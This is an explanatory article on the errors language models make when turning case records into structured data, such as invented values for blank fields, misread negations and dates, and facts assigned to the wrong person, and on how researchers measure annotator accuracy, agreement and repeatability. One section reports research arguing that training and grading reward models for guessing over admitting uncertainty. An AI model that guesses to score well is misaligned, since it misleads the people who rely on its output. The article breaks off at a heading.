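# Errors made by large language models when they turn case records into structured data, and how their reliability as annotators is measured

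## What it means to turn a case record into structured data

Structured data extraction means reading a document written in ordinary prose and entering its information in the columns of a table. A case record is a document about a single case, such as a patient, a trial, a death or a family under investigation. Each record becomes one row. Hospitals, courts and public agencies hold many such records, and nobody can count what is in them until someone has extracted the data. Organisations increasingly use large language models for this, which are programs that learn from huge collections of text and respond in text to written instructions. The models are fast and need little preparation, but they make mistakes, and a row with a mistake usually looks just like a correct one. Much of the research in this area is therefore about how to measure how often the models are wrong.

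Cancer registrars read pathology reports, operative notes and other documents to enter each patient in a registry. In *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026) gave five language models part of that job for 5,939 patients in North Carolina. In court research, Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026) used a model to turn Slovak judgments on driving offences into data on dates, places, vehicles and breath tests, as described in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*. Child-protection researchers look for risk factors in caseworkers' summaries. In *Small Models Achieve Large Language Model Performance*, Qi, Perron and colleagues (2025) tested whether models small enough to run on an agency's own computers could find domestic violence, firearms, opioids and other substance problems in files from Michigan.

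The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the National Violent Death Reporting System, which combines death certificates with coroners' and police reports. For the years 2003 to 2019, it holds about 270,000 suicide cases with more than 600 variables each, according to *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (2025). Language models fill in databases of AI incidents, which collect reports of harm involving AI systems. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* presents 1,600 incidents that a model sorted by risk, cause and severity. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes using a model to generate the harm type, severity and country.

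### Human abstractors and rule-based programs

Human abstractors used to do most of this work, and they still do much of it. A single cancer case can take a registrar several hours, and Qi and colleagues estimate that reading 250,000 child-protection records at three minutes each would take 12,500 hours. Abstractors also make errors. *Using natural language processing to extract information from clinical text* (Liu, Blake and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to automate clinical registries, cites studies that put the human error rate above 28%.

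The older kind of automation was the rule-based program, which searches text for patterns of characters. The *Cohort profile* of a tuberculosis database at St. Michael's Hospital describes a typical one. A clinician who knew the disease and someone who knew regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, together wrote rules that score each sentence for signs of, say, active tuberculosis. The program then displayed the records where its answer differed from a human label, and the pair revised the rules. Such programs need little computing power and are easy to inspect, but they match characters without regard to meaning, so a list of firearm terms will flag "Remington" whether it refers to the gunmaker or is somebody's surname.

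Machine-learning classifiers, which came next, learn patterns from examples that people have labelled. They need many examples, and for rare conditions there may be hardly any. Martin, Feng and Peng (2026), in *Comparing LLM and Fine-Tuned Model Performance on NVDRS Circumstance Extraction*, had 191,696 death narratives but only 18 positive training examples of one circumstance, substance abuse in a child victim's household. A large language model can try to fill in such a field from a written description, with no labelled examples. This approach is recent, at least in clinical registries. Liu and colleagues found 15 studies in a search up to June 2025, one of which used a generative language model.

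### What the model receives and what it returns

A schema is the list of fields to fill, with the type, allowed values and description of each. For example, the cancer registry that Fuchs and colleagues used has a field called "Laterality". Its allowed values are the digits 0 to 5 and 9, and according to its description, the code gives the side of the body where the tumour originated. A cell is one field of one record.

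Descriptions of a line or two don't settle many cases, so large projects also have a codebook, the written rules for deciding each field. CDC's *National Violent Death Reporting System Web Coding Manual* (2021) runs to more than 240 pages. Some of its rules are conventions, such as entering 30 when a document gives the time between injury and death as 15 to 30 minutes. Others change what a field means. As Martin and colleagues explain, "Household Substance Abuse" applies only if the victim was under 18 and someone else in the same household was using the substance. When they gave the model GPT-5.2 only the name of this field, it tended to answer "yes" to any mention of substance use. With the full guidance, its score rose from 0.31 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect. On some other fields, including "Caregiver Burden", the longer instructions made the results somewhat worse.

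An annotator is the person or model that fills in the fields. The word covers both because both can work from the same rules. For example, Knap and colleagues wrote one set of specifications and gave it to law students as annotation instructions and to the extraction program as a schema.

In the simplest arrangement, the model receives a single text, the prompt, containing the record, the schema and the instructions. It usually returns JSON, a plain-text format that pairs each field's name with a value, as in `"number_of_children": 2`, so other programs can read the answer. Some systems divide the task into steps. In the system that Knap and colleagues built, the model first copies out the passage that bears on a field, then converts it to the required form, so a reader can trace "2021-10-24" back to the words "On 24 October 2021".

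Software can check the form of a model's answer. Fuchs and colleagues found that models sometimes returned a code's definition instead of the code the registry needed, or returned nothing. A short program can catch both errors, but it cannot detect a wrong value that is on the allowed list.

### An example record

The following record is an invention, and far shorter than a real file.

> Report received 3 March 2025. Two children, aged 4 and 7. The mother says the father drank heavily until 2023 and does not drink now. The grandmother, who minds the children at weekends, was cited for drunk driving last month. No firearms in the home.

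The schema has eight fields, and the codebook needs only a few rules. For "caregiver drinks now", only parents count as caregivers, and the annotator answers for whichever parent's drinking the record describes. An account from a family member counts as a statement in the record. If the record does not state a field's value, the annotator enters null instead of leaving the cell empty, because an empty cell could also mean that the annotator skipped the field.

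| Field | Allowed values (or null) | Correct row | Faulty row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report date | date | 2025-03-03 | 2025-03-03 |
| Number of children | whole number | 2 | 2 |
| Ages | whole numbers | 4, 7 | 4, 7 |
| Caregiver drinks now | yes, no | no | yes |
| Firearm in home | yes, no | no | null |
| Domestic violence | yes, no | null | no |
| Number of earlier reports | whole number | null | 0 |
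| Who made the report | text | null | null |

The last three fields are null in the correct row because the record contains nothing about violence between the parents or about earlier reports, and it mentions a mother and a grandmother without identifying either as the person who contacted the agency.

The faulty row has four wrong cells. The "yes" under "caregiver drinks now" is a misreading, a wrong value for a fact that the record states. A model could make this error by taking the father's past drinking as present, or by treating the grandmother as a caregiver and her citation as evidence of current drinking. The null under "firearm in home" is an omission, because the record states the value. The "no" for domestic violence and the 0 for earlier reports are invented values, which much of the literature calls hallucinations, because the record has no information on either field. Neither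 looks strange. Plenty of families have no earlier reports, and 0 may be true of this one, but nothing in the record supports it. All eight cells would pass a format check.

Whether a cell is an error depends on the codebook, and codebooks have different rules for information that a record doesn't mention. In CDC's manual, the field for suspected alcohol use in the hours before the incident must be coded "No" if there is a narrative and it doesn't mention alcohol. "Unknown" is only for sources without a narrative that could have contained the evidence. Under this rule, the "no" for domestic violence in the faulty row would be correct. Another field in the same manual, on hospital admission, has a single code for "No, Not Collected, Not Available, Unknown", so readers of the table can't distinguish patients who weren't admitted from those whose admission status is unknown.

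Fields that the records aren't structured to include can make up a good part of a schema. The system in *Digital Registrar*, which extracts data from pathology reports, was right in 77.5% of cells on reports from outside its home institution. That rose to 88.0% when its developers excluded the fields that those reports weren't structured to include.

### Accuracy, agreement and repeatability

People who call an annotator "reliable" may mean that the annotator's answers match the record (accuracy), that they match another annotator's answers (agreement), or that they stay the same when the annotator does the same record again (repeatability). The distinction is much older than language models. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), which discusses human coders of newspapers and broadcasts, lists accuracy, reproducibility (agreement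 between independent coders) and stability (repeatability).

Annotators can agree completely, and a model can give the same output on every run, without being accurate. If two annotators both enter "yes" for "caregiver drinks now" in the example record because both have the grandmother in mind, they agree but are both wrong. A model that returns 0 earlier reports on every run is perfectly repeatable but has invented the value every time. High accuracy does guarantee fairly high agreement, because two annotators who are each right in 95% of cells can differ in at most 10%.

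Knap and colleagues found a case of this in the Slovak judgments. One field recorded the status of the driver's licence. When a judgment contained nothing about a missing or revoked licence, it was again unclear whether the annotator could infer that the licence was valid. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, two runs of the model gpt-5.6-terra agreed with each other at 0.90 but with the human-made answers at 0.51. The model had apparently applied one reading of the field consistently, and that reading often differed from the one the researchers had chosen.

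Measuring accuracy requires a right answer to compare with. A person has to produce that answer, called the reference label, and it can itself be wrong. Hayes and Krippendorff call reproducibility arguably the strongest kind of reliability and the most feasible to test. It is feasible because it takes only a second annotator and no answer key. Many studies therefore report several measures. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers classified ten incidents independently, which gave a figure for human agreement. They then settled their differences (adjudication) to produce one reference label for each rating, and the researchers compared eight models with those labels. The researchers also ran each model three times on the same incidents to see whether its answers changed. The most consistent model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the same answer 94% of the time on average.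 Ten incidents are too few to rank models that score close together, but the design measures human agreement, model accuracy and model consistency separately.

### Mistakes already in the record

Accuracy in this sense means matching the record, and the record itself may be wrong. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed patients who could read their doctors' notes online. One in five of those who had read a note reported a mistake in it, and 40% of the patients who found a mistake thought it was serious. The doctors might have disputed some of these judgements, but many such complaints concern matters of fact. One patient quoted in *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* wrote, "It's the left foot, not the right as it says in the note".

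An annotator who enters "right foot" from that note has made no extraction error, and anyone checking the cell against the record will score it as correct. Finding the mistake would require another source, such as the patient or an X-ray. Similarly, if the mother in the invented family was mistaken or was protecting the father, and he still drinks, "no" is the correct entry for "caregiver drinks now" even though it is false about the household.

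## Invented values for facts the record does not state

The 0 for earlier reports in the faulty row was an invented value. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark from the company Contextual AI, counts a value as a hallucination if the reference label is null. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), whose unrelated benchmark is also named *ExtractBench*, describe such hallucinations as the characteristic failure on dense forms, which have many boxes, often with some left blank.

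### How a blank field gets a value

Language models write an answer one token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the instructions, the record and the answer so far. The software that runs the model then picks a token, often the most probable one.

Suppose the model's answer so far ends in `"number_of_earlier_reports":`. If the record mentions two earlier reports, the token 2 is likely to have nearly all of the probability. If the record doesn't mention earlier reports, several continuations are plausible, such as 0, 1 and null. The model usually returns null only if the schema allows it and it is more probable than any number.

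The way developers phrase the request can make a guess more likely. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) uses the term "completion pressure" for what happens when a prompt names a field and requests its value: the model produces an answer whether or not the document clearly contains one. (The system in that paper also runs a second prompt, which lists whatever the document does contain, and treats a mismatch as a warning.)

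Models may also be bad at noticing that something is missing. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy that lacked about a tenth of its lines, and asked which lines were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 out of 100 across poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. When the researchers inserted foreign lines into poems instead of deleting lines, all three models they tried scored about 99.5. The researchers suggest that attention, the mechanism by which a model relates parts of a text to each other, operates on tokens that are present, and a gap has no tokens. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when a placeholder marked each gap. The models date from early 2025 and had the complete original to compare with, which an extraction model never has. The result makes it plausible that blank fields are hard for models,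 but doesn't measure how often models fill them.

### Constrained decoding

Many extraction systems use constrained decoding to make the answer fit the schema. Before picking each token, the software blocks every token that would break the required format. As Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, set out, the remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities. If *p* is the model's original probability for a token and *S* is the sum of the probabilities of all allowed tokens, the new probability is

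*p* / *S* for an allowed token, and 0 for a blocked one.

The table below applies this to a field that accepts only whole numbers. The starting probabilities are made up.

| Next token | Model's probability | After blocking null |
|---|---|---|
| null | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The constraint changes the most probable answer from null to 0, and the new probability of 60% makes the model look fairly confident. The software guarantees that the answer has the right form, but it can't check whether the answer is true because it compares tokens only with the schema, not with the record.

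The remedy is to allow null, which schema languages treat separately from whether a field is required. "Required" means that the field's name must appear in the answer. If a required field accepts null, the model has to give an explicit answer but doesn't have to give a number. If the field is optional, the model can leave it out, which is as ambiguous as an empty cell. *ExtractBench* from Contextual AI therefore records missing fields and nulls separately. *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026) describes a system for sarcoma case reports that makes a similar distinction. The system enters "unknown" or an empty list in its database when a report doesn't mention something, and keeps a separate log of fields on which extraction failed.

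A restrictive data type can lead a model to invent part of a value. If a note describes a patient's fall as "last spring" and the field accepts only full dates, the model must either return null and lose the season, or make up a month and a day.

Some schemas require facts that the source is unlikely to contain. In *Method for Aggregating Unstructured Data Using LLM*, Lazebnyi, Tereshkina and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini convert 1,200 computer log files into rows with seven required fields. Two of these were the root cause of the error and the recommended action, which a log often doesn't give. Before any checking, 18.2% of the responses contained a hallucination. The researchers mention invented error codes, IP addresses and timestamps as typical risks, so those two fields can't explain all of the hallucinations.

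### Whether a required format makes models reason worse

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that format requirements can lower the quality of a model's reasoning, especially when constrained decoding enforces JSON, although the same restrictions improved accuracy on classification tasks.

Lee and colleagues tried to find out where the loss comes from. They gave ten models writing tasks and problems in mathematics, science and logic. In some runs the prompt only asked for a format, and in others constrained decoding also enforced it. Among the six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Most of the loss therefore came from the prompt. These models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they first answered freely and then put the answer into the required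 format.

Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored about as well or only slightly worse when the prompt asked for a format. Enforcing a format other than JSON could still lower scores sharply. GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59.4 points with enforced XML but rose by 2.2 with enforced JSON.

None of these tasks involved extraction, and copying a date from a court judgment has little in common with competition mathematics. The finding is most relevant to organisations that run open-weight models on their own computers, and to fields that need a calculation or a judgement. It also concerns a different problem from invention, because even a model that reasons flawlessly has to put a number in a field that doesn't accept null.

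### Defaults, background knowledge and redacted passages

Even when they can return null, models often give "no" or 0 for facts the record does not state. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) compared three prompts for the same 17 fields about hospital discharge summaries. Each field could be "yes", "no" or "not documented", with "no" reserved for things the summary explicitly ruled out. When GPT-5.4 nano gave different answers under different prompts, 68.6% of the disagreements were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". The wording of the prompt affected how the model recorded missing information more than whether it reported a finding as present.

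Murin had no reference labels, so there is no way to know which prompt was right. In each disagreement, though, at least one answer must be wrong, because either the "no" was invented or "not documented" missed an explicit denial. The full-size GPT-5.4 was no more consistent across prompts than the nano version. Its median chance-corrected agreement was 0.68, compared with 0.69 for nano. With identical prompts, agreement between the two models was only 0.32 to 0.43, but it rose to about 0.7 when Murin merged "no" with "not documented".

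A default value can be correct if the codebook specifies it, as CDC's manual does for suspected alcohol use. Defaults are a problem when the codebook gives no rule for missing information, as with the driver's licence in the Slovak judgments, because the model then applies a rule that nobody chose.

Models may also invent values based on what they learned in training. Zhu, Wang and Wen (2026), whose *BatteryLake* project assembles published data on battery ageing, warn that a model may guess a battery's chemistry from the name of the dataset. In medical records, a model might enter "female" for a breast cancer patient whose sex the note doesn't give. This guess would nearly always be right, but when the patient is a man, the error would hide him from a study of breast cancer in men.

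Invented values can also come from the prompt. Developers often include a completed row as an example, and if that row has 2 under "earlier reports", the model may be more likely to enter 2 in every blank cell. An easy test is to change the 2 to a 7 and count the sevens in the output.

Models can also invent text to fill gaps left by redaction. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had a June 2023 version of GPT-4 summarise 100 notes. De-identification had removed personal details and, in places, medical information from the notes. The most common kind of hallucination, with 15 cases, was text that filled in a redacted passage. One summary gave the diagnosis as vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the patient had a migraine. Marking the gaps helped models considerably in *AbsenceBench*, but the task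 there was to list what was missing, not to write a fluent summary.

Some of the extra values a model adds are true. In *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset on an industrial coating process called cold spray, human labellers often left certain fields empty because they had nothing further to add. The model often filled these fields with summaries of information already in other columns. A scorer who compares the model's table with the labellers' will find a value where there should be none, even though the model made nothing up.

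### Training that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers train and test models in ways that encourage guessing. In the first stage of training, a model learns the patterns in a huge collection of text. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays have no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it has hardly seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, their theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

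Later training is partly meant to reduce such errors. However, most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns 0. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) likewise argues that the best strategy under this kind of grading is never to abstain.

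Penalising wrong answers changes the incentive to guess. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a one-point penalty, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With a three-point penalty, the threshold is 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the leading benchmarks to stop penalising abstention. They think adding a few specialised hallucination tests would do little as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing.

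"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with an example that resembles a blank field in a case record. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The argument only partly applies to extraction. The birthday question tests the model's memory, whereas an extraction model has the whole record in its prompt. Null is also the correct answer when the record doesn't state a value, so a test can award a point for it, as the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues does. A test that scores only fields whose values the records state restores the incentive to guess, because it doesn't penalize invented values in the other fields. A habit of guessing in exams may plausibly carry over to blank fields, but the incentive argument alone can't establish that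 it does.

### Where inference ends and invention begins

Annotators can correctly infer many values that the record doesn't state directly. If a clinical note dated 3 March 2025 records that symptoms began six weeks ago, an annotator can infer an onset date of 20 January 2025. That date is probably more precise than the patient meant, so a good codebook specifies whether to enter the day, only the month, or a date flagged as "approximate".

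The 4-year-old in the example record is a harder case. A child who was 4 on 3 March 2025 was born between 4 March 2020 and 3 March 2021. The birth year is about five times as likely to be 2020 as 2021, but both are possible. Entering "2020" as the year of birth is therefore a guess, and a full date of birth would be invented.

A workable test is whether the value follows from the record and the codebook's rules. Zhu and colleagues apply a strict version, in which the model must quote a passage that entails the value. This would exclude much of what clinical researchers want. *Combining Clinician Expertise with Prompt Engineering enhances Small Language Models Reliability*, a study of cancer records, says that the task requires inference beyond explicit statements. Lazebnyi and colleagues go much further. Their model infers a suitable value from context when the text states none, and they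 present this as a feature of their method. Some of those values would count as hallucinations in *BatteryLake*, so two projects could report quite different hallucination rates for identical output.

### Measured rates and their denominators

A larger source of variation is the denominator researchers use. Suppose a project extracts 20 fields from each of 50 records, which makes 1,000 cells. The records state no value for 100 of them. The model correctly returns null for 90 of those and invents a value for the other 10. It gets the remaining 900 cells right.

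| What the rate is a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cells | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| Cells that the model filled | 10 of 910 | 1.1% |
| Cells for which the record has no value | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Records, if each invention is in a different one | 10 of 50 | 20% |

All four rates describe the same ten errors. Published figures vary even more, because the models, the documents and the definitions differ as well.

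The lowest rate comes from the abstract of a study by Koevorden and colleagues, who compared an open-source model with physicians on the files of 60 patients with head and neck cancer. Six clinical experts judged 2,555 extracted values and classed 0.16%, or about four, as hallucinations. They may have classed some unsupported additions to otherwise correct answers as "overcomplete", a separate category.

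*Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) used MedGemma 3 to rebuild part of a hospital's research database. The model gave a value where the reference had none in 13 of 1,063 cases, or 1.2%. The denominator includes every possible combination of variable and value, and in most of these the error could not occur. The model also tended to return null, which can never count as an invented value. For three variables it returned nothing at all, although the reference contained values.

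Lazebnyi and colleagues compared two methods on 45 financial documents. An existing pipeline, LLM-TKIE, had a hallucination rate of 28.7%, against 3.5% for the method they had developed themselves. These rates are the shares of documents in which the method filled at least one field that the document didn't contain. If each document had 20 fields and the errors were independent, inventing values in only 1.7% of fields would produce the 28.7% rate. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of documents, since 13 out of 45 would be 28.9% and two would be 4.4%, and the researchers don't explain why.

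| Study | Model or method | Material | Rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koevorden and colleagues | open-source model | cancer files | 0.16% | 2,555 values |
| Neuse and colleagues | MedGemma 3 | bowel disease records | 1.2% | 1,063 variable-value combinations |
| Lazebnyi and colleagues | own method | financial documents | 3.5% | 45 documents |
| Lazebnyi and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, unchecked | log files | 18.2% | 1,200 responses |
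| Lazebnyi and colleagues | LLM-TKIE | financial documents | 28.7% | 45 documents |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 (2023) | emergency notes | 42% | 100 summaries |

The last row is about free-text summaries, which give a model far more room to add things than the cells of a table do.

The most useful rate for predicting how many values a model will invent in new records would be the share of cells it fills when they should be blank, but none of these rates measures that. The model in the worked example fills 10% of such cells. If the next 1,000 cells include 600 for which the records have no value, it will invent about 60 values, filling 6% of all cells. Those 60 would make up 13% of the values in the finished table, even if every other value were correct. A rate of 0.16% from well-documented cancer patients is therefore a poor guide to the rate for a schema full of rare events.

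There is less information on newer models. Zhang and colleagues tested coding agents built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in June and July 2026. The agents scored 95.4 and 82.4 out of 100 on dense documents, where the researchers consider invented values typical. The scores reflect every kind of error, including misreadings and omissions, so they don't show how often the agents invented values. The researchers also work for a company whose own product ranked first.

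### What reduces invention

The easiest measure is to let every field accept null and to define in the codebook what it means when a record does not mention a fact. Murin's results suggest that the definition matters as much as the option, since all three prompts offered "not documented" and still led to different answers. One prompt tended to differ from the other two on several fields, for instance by producing "no" for cognitive impairment where they produced "not documented". Murin had a model rewrite this prompt using examples, and the disagreements that the rewrite targeted fell from 547 to 75. This drop shows that the prompts' answers became more alike, but not that they became more accurate.

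It also helps to skip questions that don't apply to a patient, because a model can't invent a value for a field it is never asked to fill. Neuse and colleagues had their model look for details of cancer only in patients for whom it had already found a history of cancer, though they did this to save computing costs. With this approach, a mistake about the patient's history affects all the fields that depend on it.

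Telling a model not to invent information is not enough to prevent it. Williams and colleagues instructed the models not to include any information absent from the note, but 42% of GPT-4's summaries and 64% of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's still contained hallucinations.

A stricter approach is to require evidence for every value. In *BatteryLake*, the model must support each value with a word-for-word quotation or abstain, and the instructions forbid it to fill gaps from general knowledge. A program then searches the source for the quotation and discards the value if it isn't there. The sarcoma system runs a similar check, sends rejected answers back to the model with an error message, and stops retrying a field after three failed attempts.

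Searching the record for the quoted text catches invented quotations, but a genuine quotation can be irrelevant. In the example record, a model could enter 1 under earlier reports and quote the sentence about the grandmother's citation for drunk driving. The search would find the sentence and accept the value, even though the citation is not an earlier report. A string search can't determine whether a passage supports the answer, so a person or another method has to check that.

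Strict evidence rules also increase omissions. If a rule eliminated all 10 inventions in the worked example but turned 45 of the 900 correct values into nulls, the table would have more wrong cells than before. Zhu and colleagues accept such losses at first, then recover some by searching the research paper that accompanies the dataset. They don't report how many inventions their rules prevent. Neuse and colleagues also had the model return a quotation with each value, so their 1.2% rate was measured with an evidence requirement in place. They have no run without that requirement for comparison.

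Most of the measured reductions in invented values come from comparing several answers. Lazebnyi and colleagues queried GPT-4o mini repeatedly about each log file and flagged answers that differed too much. The hallucination rate fell from 18.2% to 3.8% with the setting labeled N=3, and to 1.5% with N=5, which used eight times as many tokens as a single query. Part of this reduction may be flagged answers that went to a person for checking. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review, cites a drop from about 2.5% to 0.25% for a method that combined GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus, but does not give the denominator. Comparison works best on guesses that vary, like the three birthdays, and misses any invented value that the model repeats every time.

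## Stated facts that the model misreads

Requiring the model to quote the record does little to prevent misreadings, because the record often contains words that seem to support the wrong value. A model that wrongly enters "yes" under "caregiver drinks now" can quote "drank heavily" from the example record.

### Negated and hedged findings

In a radiology report, "(–) Metastasis" means the radiologist saw no sign that a cancer had spread. A model that overlooks the minus sign enters "yes" under "metastasis". Negation was also among the three most common causes of error when Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *MedError*, sorted 1,187 errors from four earlier extraction systems by cause.

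Newer models recognise most negations. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three models delete the negated statements from 1,200 radiology reports, then checked what happened to words such as "fracture" and "metastasis". GPT-5.3 Chat caught 98.8% of the negations in ordinary sentences and 97.2% of those in symbols or telegraphic notes. The open-weight Gemma 4 caught 97.4% of the negations in sentences but only 81.5% of the others.

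Models make more errors on hedged statements. "Pneumonia cannot be excluded" is neither a yes nor a no, so a schema with only those two values needs a rule for it. A third value, "possible", helps only if the model uses it. In *Beyond Negation Detection*, Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on statements from clinical notes. It scored 0.937 out of 1 for present conditions and 0.891 for absent ones, but only 0.692 for possible ones. The researchers work for a company that sells a competing product, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

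A model can have high overall accuracy and still miss hedges, because hedges are fairly rare. In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, GPT-4o's labels for X-ray reports were 98.1% to 99.0% accurate, but the model identified only some of the findings that people had marked as uncertain.

Models can mistake a planned treatment for one that was given. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* describes several calls in which a doctor said a drug was being considered or was ready to give, and the model's summary listed it as given. In a table, this error would record a treatment the patient may never have had.

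### Past, present and several dates

A model that reads "Injected heroin until 2016, none since" in a case record should enter "no" under "currently injects". If it enters "yes", it has identified the drug and the behaviour but missed "until" and "since", the only words that distinguish this patient from a current user.

A note's wording doesn't always show whether a condition is still active. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) report in *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning* that their model struggled to determine this from "hypertension diagnosed several years ago". Doctors would normally assume that the hypertension was still active, since high blood pressure seldom goes away, but they would assume that pneumonia diagnosed several years ago had resolved.

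Records also give several dates for what looks like one event. Suppose a police file reads "Assault on 2 June, reported 5 June, charges filed 11 July". Any of the three dates is defensible if the field is just called "date", but a model that enters 5 June under "date of incident" has misread the file.

Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Extraction of Clinical Course Information From Psychiatric Discharge Summaries*, trained four small models on summaries from a hospital in Taiwan and examined their errors. The most common cause was ambiguous time information, which accounted for 55 of 179 errors. One patient's record gave autism diagnosed at age 4 and mood symptoms from age 15, and the model sometimes mixed up the two onsets. It also counted episodes of illness as hospital stays, which inflated the number of admissions. The best model gave the right onset for 77.2% of patients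 and the right number of episodes for 62.4%.

The same model scored 0.991 at finding calendar dates in individual sentences, compared with 0.888 for vague expressions like "recent months". It had more difficulty connecting each time to the right event and combining events from across the summary.

Some apparent errors about time are scoring errors. In *Leveraging Generative Large Language Models for Temporal Relation Extraction*, a model extracted time relations for rare-disease diagnoses from French clinical notes. Only 53% of these relations were correct under automatic scoring, but human reviewers judged 85% to be correct. The figures differed partly because the reference labels were incomplete.

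### The wrong person

A patient's record can mention other people. A note might read "No heart disease. Sister had MI at 45", where MI means myocardial infarction, or heart attack. A model that enters "yes" under "heart attack" has assigned the sister's history to the patient.

This kind of error can also get into the answer key. In *ClinicalBench*, Stinard (2026) built 400 questions about 43 hospital patients. A program generated the first reference answers, and a physician partly corrected them. Eight of the remaining answers still attributed a disease from the family-history section to the patient, so a model that read those records correctly would lose points.

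Pronouns can lead a model to attribute a fact to the wrong person. One psychiatric note in *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* describes a mother who visits her daughter (the patient) or the patient's father every day, and adds that it is "difficult for her to set boundaries". "Her" referred to the patient, but a language model that rewrote the note in plainer language attributed the difficulty to the father.

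Misread facts and invented values can overlap. If the note mentions the sister's heart attack but nothing about the patient's own heart, the correct entry is null, so "yes" counts as an invented value even though the model got it by misreading the note. Researchers who classify errors by cause will therefore report fewer invented values than researchers who compare cells with the reference.

### Abbreviations and fixed categories

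In the stroke records that Kim and colleagues used, "CA" meant cancer in some places and cardiac arrest in others. "CVA", for cerebrovascular accident, sometimes referred to an old stroke instead of the current one. A codebook can list local abbreviations, but a program that always expands "CA" to "cancer" will misread every "CA" that means cardiac arrest. Ordinary words can also be ambiguous, and "fall" produced many false alarms in the older systems that Liu, Fu and colleagues examined.

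Fitting free text to a fixed category is also difficult, because the annotator must know both what the record means and how the schema defines the category. A patient who takes oxycodone after an operation uses a prescription opioid in the everyday sense, but if the codebook reserves that field for misuse, the right answer is "no". Choosing the right field can also be difficult. *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data* describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro, when processing breast cancer reports, confused a field for an exact distance with a free-text "Other" field when the report didn't clearly give a number.

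### Conflicting and superseded statements

A court file might contain the sentences "On 4 May 2023 the trial court dismissed the claim" and "On 9 January 2024 the appeal court reversed that ruling and awarded damages". If the field is "final outcome", "dismissed" is wrong, although it accurately describes an earlier stage of the case. If the field is named only "outcome", the annotator can't tell which stage to use, so the codebook needs a rule, such as taking the latest decision in the file.

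Doctors often copy text from earlier visits into new clinical notes, and the old text can contradict the new. Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, found notes whose history section recorded more coughing while the assessment section described the patient as "clinically stable". For questions about diagnosis, they prompted the model to follow the assessment section whenever the two disagreed. Such a rule makes the answers consistent, but it produces wrong answers if the outdated text is in the preferred section.

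### Misreadings in the example record

The example about the family contains four opportunities for misreading.

| Words in the record | Wrong value | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| "No firearms in the home" | Firearm in home: yes | Missed negation |
| "drank heavily until 2023" | Caregiver drinks now: yes | Past taken as present |
| "cited for drunk driving last month" | Caregiver drinks now: yes | Citation assigned to a parent |
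| "minds the children at weekends" | Caregiver drinks now: yes | Grandmother counted as a caregiver |

The words "the mother says" could also make a model uncertain, but a family member's account is acceptable under the codebook. There are no ambiguous abbreviations, and the father's drinking and the grandmother's are separate facts, so they don't conflict.

Three of the four misreadings put the same wrong value in the table, but they need different remedies. Repeating in the prompt that only parents count as caregivers would help with the last of these but not the other two. The finished table doesn't show which misreading occurred, so finding out requires checking the model's supporting quotation or the record.

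### The endometriosis reports

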